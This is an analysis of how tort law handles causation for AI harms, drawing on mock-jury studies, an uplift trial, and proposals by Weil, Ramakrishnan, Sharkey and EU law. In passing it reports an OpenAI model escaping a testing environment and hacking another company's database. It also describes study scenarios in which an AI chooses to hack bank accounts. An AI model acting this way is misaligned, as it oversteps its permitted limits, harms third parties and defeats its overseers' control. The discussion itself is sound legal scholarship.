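A user who deliberately commits a crime is a more serious obstacle. Courts often hold that the crime breaks the causal link between an earlier party's carelessness and the harm, unless the earlier party should have guarded against that very crime. The outcome may depend partly on how jurors think about causes. Carro and Lagnado investigated this in five online studies with British and American participants, who read a story in which a user, an AI system and sometimes other parties contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome on scales from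 0 to 100, and judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

The ratings depended heavily on who had chosen the crime. When the user asked the system only to make money and the system decided on hacking, participants gave the system an average of 79.5 for causation and the user 50.9. When the user ordered the hacking, the user received 82 and the system 62.2. Having the system choose its own goal as well as the method made no significant difference. In another study, an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants saw the human as the greater cause, whether the AI had ordered the crime or only asked for money.

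Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer who ignored the results about as causal as the user who ordered the crime. They rated the developer who skipped the tests about as causal as the AI that chose the crime. Adding a developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

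These results should encourage a plaintiff who wants to sue a developer, because participants did not think a user's crime excused the company. But participants knew exactly what each party had done, which a real plaintiff would have to prove. The stories also involved one incident and one AI system, so they are weak evidence of how a jury would treat a loss with dozens of contributors. One result suggests that having more contributors might help defendants. When the researchers split the system into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, the causal rating of the user who had asked only for money fell from 50.9 to about 25.

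### Opaque models

Developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular output. Kim reports that the European Commission warned this could make it "very hard or even impossible" for victims to link a harmful output to anyone's conduct. Kim considers such worries overstated, because a model given the same input under the same relevant conditions produces the same output.

If Kim is right, an expert could test causation directly by running the same request with and without a safeguard that the developer had left out, and checking whether the harmful answer disappeared. The expert would not need to understand the model's internal workings. But the test requires the original model and a record of the conversation, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

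Opacity also affects proximate cause, because a developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the particular failure. Lior replies that courts should ask only whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. She argues that AI companies know their systems may pursue goals other than the ones people gave them, and sell the systems anyway. Under existing law, judges could take her approach, but they could also define the risk more narrowly, which would favor the developer.

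### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

An AI developer can argue that the user would have managed with an ordinary internet search or another company's model, just as an oil company can argue that the sea would have risen without its emissions.

A randomized trial in a biology laboratory offers some evidence about the internet search. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants received no training in the techniques and had to choose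 the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and generally got further through the procedures. Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

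By the formula used for floods, a ratio of 1.42 implies a probability of about 30% that a novice who succeeded with AI would have failed without it, which is too low to prove causation. At the top of the ratio's range, the probability is 62%, so the trial doesn't settle whether causation could be proved. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

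The results also apply only to models from mid-2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not test whether a competitor's model would have done as well, because participants in the AI group could switch among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It compared having all three companies' models with having none. In a real case, a record of what the attackers asked and where they were stuck beforehand would be better evidence than any average from a trial.

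### How AI differs from climate change

AI harm is easier to trace than climate harm in some ways. A few companies develop most of the leading models, while greenhouse gases come from billions of sources. Developers may also keep logs that show which system produced a message and for whom, whereas carbon dioxide in the air carries no record of the company that sold the fuel. But a developer may delete its logs, and it may never have had any for a model that people can download and run on their own computers.

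But AI harms have no common unit like the ton of carbon dioxide, which scientists use to add up emissions and assign shares. Nobody can add a fraudulent email to a lost job, and even two fraudulent emails may do very different amounts of damage. Users and requests are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of harm.

Market share liability requires products to be equally risky, but AI systems may differ greatly in how often they help criminals. This is a problem for Lior's proposal to use the doctrine when victims cannot tell which company's AI injured them. She thinks the doctrine suits an industry in which a few large companies sell similar systems.

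Suppose there are only two developers. Developer A has 40% of all use and lets through 1% of requests for help with fraud. Developer B has 60% and lets through 10%. If fraud requests follow overall use, and each request that gets through leads to one fraud of the same size, 10,000 requests produce these results:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests received | 4,000 | 6,000 |
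| Frauds that result | 40 | 600 |
| Share of all fraud | about 6% | about 94% |
| Share of damages under market share liability | 40% | 60% |

If the victims lost $1 million in total, A would pay $400,000 for frauds that cost them $62,500. The real gap could be wider, because criminals would probably learn which system helped them more. If 90% of the fraud requests went to B, A would account for only about 1% of the fraud.

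Market share liability would also weaken the incentive to improve. Suppose A had once let through 10% of fraud requests, like B, and then spent money on better safeguards. Total frauds would have fallen from 1,000 to 640. A would receive only 40% of the savings in damages, and B would receive the other 60% without doing anything.

Alternatively, a court could hold each developer liable for the fraud that its own system assisted, but only if the court had reliable logs. Even then, A could argue that B's system would have helped the same criminals. Suppose A had refused the 40 requests it let through, and each criminal had then tried B once. If B let through 10% of these requests, as it does with other fraud requests, about 4 would have succeeded anyway, and only the other 36 would have depended on A's failure. If B let through 90% of fraud requests, only about 4 would have depended on A's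 failure. The but-for test therefore protects a careless developer more when its competitors are also careless.

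## How proposals for AI liability deal with causation

Most proposals for AI liability make carelessness easier to prove or remove the need to prove it. Few change the but-for test, so they mainly help victims who already know whose system harmed them.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to extend strict liability to advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that under strict liability, people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were.

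American courts apply strict liability to uncommon activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Judges could decide that training and deploying unpredictable AI systems qualifies, or a legislature could require them to. A plaintiff would then not have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but she would still have to prove that the developer's system caused her injury.

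In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that no company could pay for. A bankrupt developer cannot compensate anyone, and nobody can sue after human extinction, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason for caution. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller, related incident reaches court.

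Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $5 million of damage. The court finds that an incident like this carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The punitive damages would equal the expected loss:

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The developer would pay $105 million in total.

The calculation becomes harder if smaller incidents are also unlikely. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller incident that leads to a lawsuit. The developer would pay nothing nine times out of ten, so the award in the tenth case would have to be $1 billion to make the developer's expected cost $100 million. Nobody has good data on catastrophes that have never happened, and if the court overestimated the risk tenfold, the award would be ten times too high.

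In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the article, Weil limits the extra damages to cases in which the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the larger one. Otherwise a developer might eliminate the small incidents and leave the main danger in place. He concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few small incidents before a large one. Compulsory insurance would help in that case, because a developer would have to convince an insurer to cover a powerful system before training or deploying it.

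He also admits that the punitive damages would probably require legislation. Courts now award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred.

Weil's proposal uses liability for injuries caused by a single AI system to deter disasters. It does little about harm caused by many systems at once, and Weil does not claim that it does more. He contrasts AI with greenhouse gases because he expects that victims will often be able to trace AI harm to a specific system. If a hospital cannot show whose AI agent broke into its computers, it gets no compensation and the developer pays no punitive damages.

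### Negligence with easier proof

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues that courts should keep negligence as the main rule for AI and make it easier for victims to use. One reason for keeping negligence is that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models. A model that can find security flaws may help some criminals and many more defenders, and strict liability would make the developer pay for the crimes without crediting it for the protection.

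Ramakrishnan would first widen the duty of care, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Without such a duty, a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no claim against anybody, because nobody can sue the agent and negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss.

He would also create a malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, a jury could find the developer careless from that behavior alone. The plaintiff would not need an expert witness on the developer's safety practices, which matters because many qualified experts have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

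Under both changes, the plaintiff must still prove causation, an issue on which Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous medical advice. The victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil argues that the opacity of AI systems makes this very hard to prove. Strict liability would avoid this problem, because the victim would only have to show that the model's advice injured her.

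Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed this requirement. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and his shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain did not try to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), another appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

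These cases support Ramakrishnan's argument when one system has injured someone. They help less with diffuse harm, because the judges knew who had been careless and doubted only whether more care would have prevented the injury. A fraud victim may not be able to tell which company's model wrote the message.

Ramakrishnan points out that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help a plaintiff whose evidence of causation is weak. He suggests, though he calls the idea speculative, that judges might examine causation more strictly if plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness. In that case, strict liability could make some claims harder to win.

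His argument about bankruptcy concerns disasters whose damages exceed the developer's assets. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything if either disaster happens, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, which would save the company.

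This is a good objection to strict liability with ordinary damages, but a weaker one to Weil's full proposal. If each release were sure to produce one smaller incident first, the punitive damages would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. The developer could pay either amount, so it would have a reason to choose the safer release. But Weil's answer depends on the smaller incident happening and on a court being able to tell a $1 trillion risk from a $5 trillion one.

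Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence covers the decision to release a model. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that if current science cannot prevent a failure, the developer has not omitted any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. He cites a British judge's 1951 remark that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He also cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Precedent favors Ramakrishnan's argument, though it is uncertain how often juries would find that a developer should not have released a popular product.

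The but-for test can reward developers for making their models harder to trace. A company that lets anyone download its model has no logs of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can hold the more dangerous kind of release against the developer. But a jury can consider the release only if the victims can identify the model.

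He does not think better tort rules would be enough. A developer that tests for dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages testing. A developer facing a ruinous judgment may also take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He calls after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts or officials checking their work. A judge who agreed could only urge legislators to act, which Ewing and Kysar call a plea. Weil also accepts that liability needs other policies alongside it, so they disagree more about strict liability than about regulation.

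### Treating AI as a product

In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey reject the search for one rule and would instead apply negligence to some uses of AI, products liability or strict liability to others, and special legislation where none of these works. They consider choosing among these rules a bigger challenge than the opacity of AI. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a product's design was defective without reconstructing how the system reached its decision.

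That addresses much of the worry about proving carelessness or a defect. It also suits the variety of AI harms, since a chatbot that defames someone and a self-driving car that hits someone raise different issues. But a victim who does not know which chatbot was involved cannot start by showing that its design was defective.

Products liability can help when several companies contributed to one product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts have held makers of components as well as finished goods liable. The developer of a general-purpose model might therefore share liability for a faulty medical app another company built on it. She also cites *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that the maker of a turbine could be responsible for failing to warn about asbestos parts someone else added later. By analogy, a developer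 might have to guard against dangerous changes it has reason to expect customers to make.

Sharkey expects lawsuits to bring out information about AI risks, as they have with drugs, while Ramakrishnan fears that they will discourage developers from looking for those risks. Both effects are plausible, because a lawsuit can reveal what a company knew, and a company that might be sued has a reason to avoid learning things that could be used against it. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a drug, so they cannot easily avoid learning about its risks. Sharkey wants a similar combination of advance review and liability for AI.

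Ramakrishnan also notes that American products liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a testing environment and hacked into another company's database. If OpenAI had not yet supplied the model to anyone, the victim would need a different kind of claim, such as negligence.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026). It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

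The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

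Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court will then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Under the directive, claimants can recover for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. It does not cover property used only for professional purposes, data used even partly for professional purposes, or purely financial losses. It therefore suits someone injured by a single system. It could also help people injured in a larger disaster if they could show that a defective product contributed. It does not help rejected job applicants or most people who lose money to AI-assisted fraud.

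Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. But the victim must first establish that each company is liable, so the rule does not help a victim who cannot identify the company whose model wrote a fraudulent message.

Member states have until the same December date to put the directive into national law, and courts have yet to test how much its presumptions help claimants. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. In some of those cases, courts would have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, a link that Weil considers very hard to prove. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. Europeans who sue over carelessness will still depend on each country's rules of proof.

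### Proof and payment for groups

Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, also address cases where statistics show that an AI system harmed a group but not which members it harmed.

Suppose a lender's AI system turns down 2,500 applicants from an ethnic minority, and an unbiased system would have turned down 2,000. The bias denied 500 people a loan, but nobody can tell which 500. The formula used for floods converts the ratio of 1.25 into only a 20% probability that any given rejected applicant lost out because of the bias. Each of them would fail the usual test in an individual suit, and the lender would pay nothing.

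A court could instead calculate damages for the whole group without requiring individual proof. If each of the 500 wrongful rejections cost $4,000, the lender would owe $2 million, or $800 for each of the 2,500 applicants. The 500 victims would recover a fifth of their losses, and the other 2,000 applicants would receive money for a loss they never suffered. But the lender would still be deterred, because it would pay for all the harm it did.

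The law professor David Rosenberg proposed sharing damages in this way for mass exposure to toxic substances, but judges have been reluctant to adopt the idea without legislation. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court criticized the use of statistical samples to decide class claims, calling it "Trial by Formula". It also objected that many managers had made the employment decisions at issue. If an employer runs every application through one algorithm, plaintiffs might have the common cause that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. Customers harmed by a chatbot may find a common cause harder to show, because each had a different conversation.

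Suits over training data reverse the climate problem, because the many contributors who each made too little difference are the plaintiffs rather than the defendants. A language model would probably be just as profitable without any one author's book, so an author who sues for a share of the profits cannot show that her book produced any. Without thousands of such books, though, the model might be unsellable. A class action brings all the authors into one case, but class action law does not generally recognize a group claim that no individual member holds.

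Group-level proof therefore works best when one company has harmed many people. A class of fraud victims could add up its losses but still not know how to divide them among several developers. The court would need something like market share liability, which could charge the safer developer too much. A class action also would not help young people who missed out on entry-level work, because combining claims that involve no legal wrong does not create one.

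A compensation fund could pay victims without anyone having to identify a responsible company. Tran examines funds and insurance schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and other risks as possible models for AI harm that crosses borders. These schemes use tools such as liability without fault, pooled money, and rules that direct all claims to one party. Tran does not propose a specific design, partly because countries competing over AI may be unwilling to cooperate on one.

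Tran also doubts that existing compensation schemes justify spending public money on compensating AI harms. Governments support vaccine schemes because vaccination benefits everyone, which is harder to say of a private company's chatbot. Developers could pay for the fund instead, but someone would have to set their contributions. A levy based on use would have the same flaw as market share liability. A levy based on the harm each company did would preserve the deterrent but require the information that victims lack.

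A fund also needs a rule for deciding who receives money. Administrators of a vaccine program know who received which vaccine and can list the recognized side effects, but administrators of a fund for lost entry-level jobs could not distinguish an applicant displaced by AI from one who would have been unemployed anyway. If the fund paid every young person looking for work in an exposed occupation, it would in effect be unemployment insurance. That might be a good policy, but it would no longer depend on who caused the harm.

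### How jurors divide the fault

Even a plaintiff who proves causation may lose part of her damages when the jury divides the fault, because jurors may blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors to study how they would divide blame. Each read two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

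The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI system in at least one story.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), participants shifted some of the AI's fault to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it to the company. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed the split to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. Under the common rule that deducts the victim's share of fault from damages, this change would reduce the victim's recovery for a $100,000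 injury from $90,000 to $75,000.

The 73% figure exaggerates the problem, because many participants scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. After allowing for this, the researchers found that extra fault went to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), or about 7% of all the judgments they analyzed. They also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without removing the AI, so some participants may just have changed their minds. The participants also decided alone, without hearing from lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

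In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their fault percentages into money. Some learned about rules with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability, under which a company with even 1% of the fault might have to pay the user's share too. Participants who wanted to help the victim could have raised the company's share just enough to trigger the rule, but judgments crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who learned only about rules without thresholds. Across all the rules, thresholds made an outcome favorable to the victim an estimated 3.9 percentage points more likely (range 0.3 to 7.6).

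Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect from the deployer if the user had no money. The rule would not have helped in the 23 judgments that assigned the AI's fault only to the victim. It would also apply only after the plaintiff showed that each careless party helped cause the harm.
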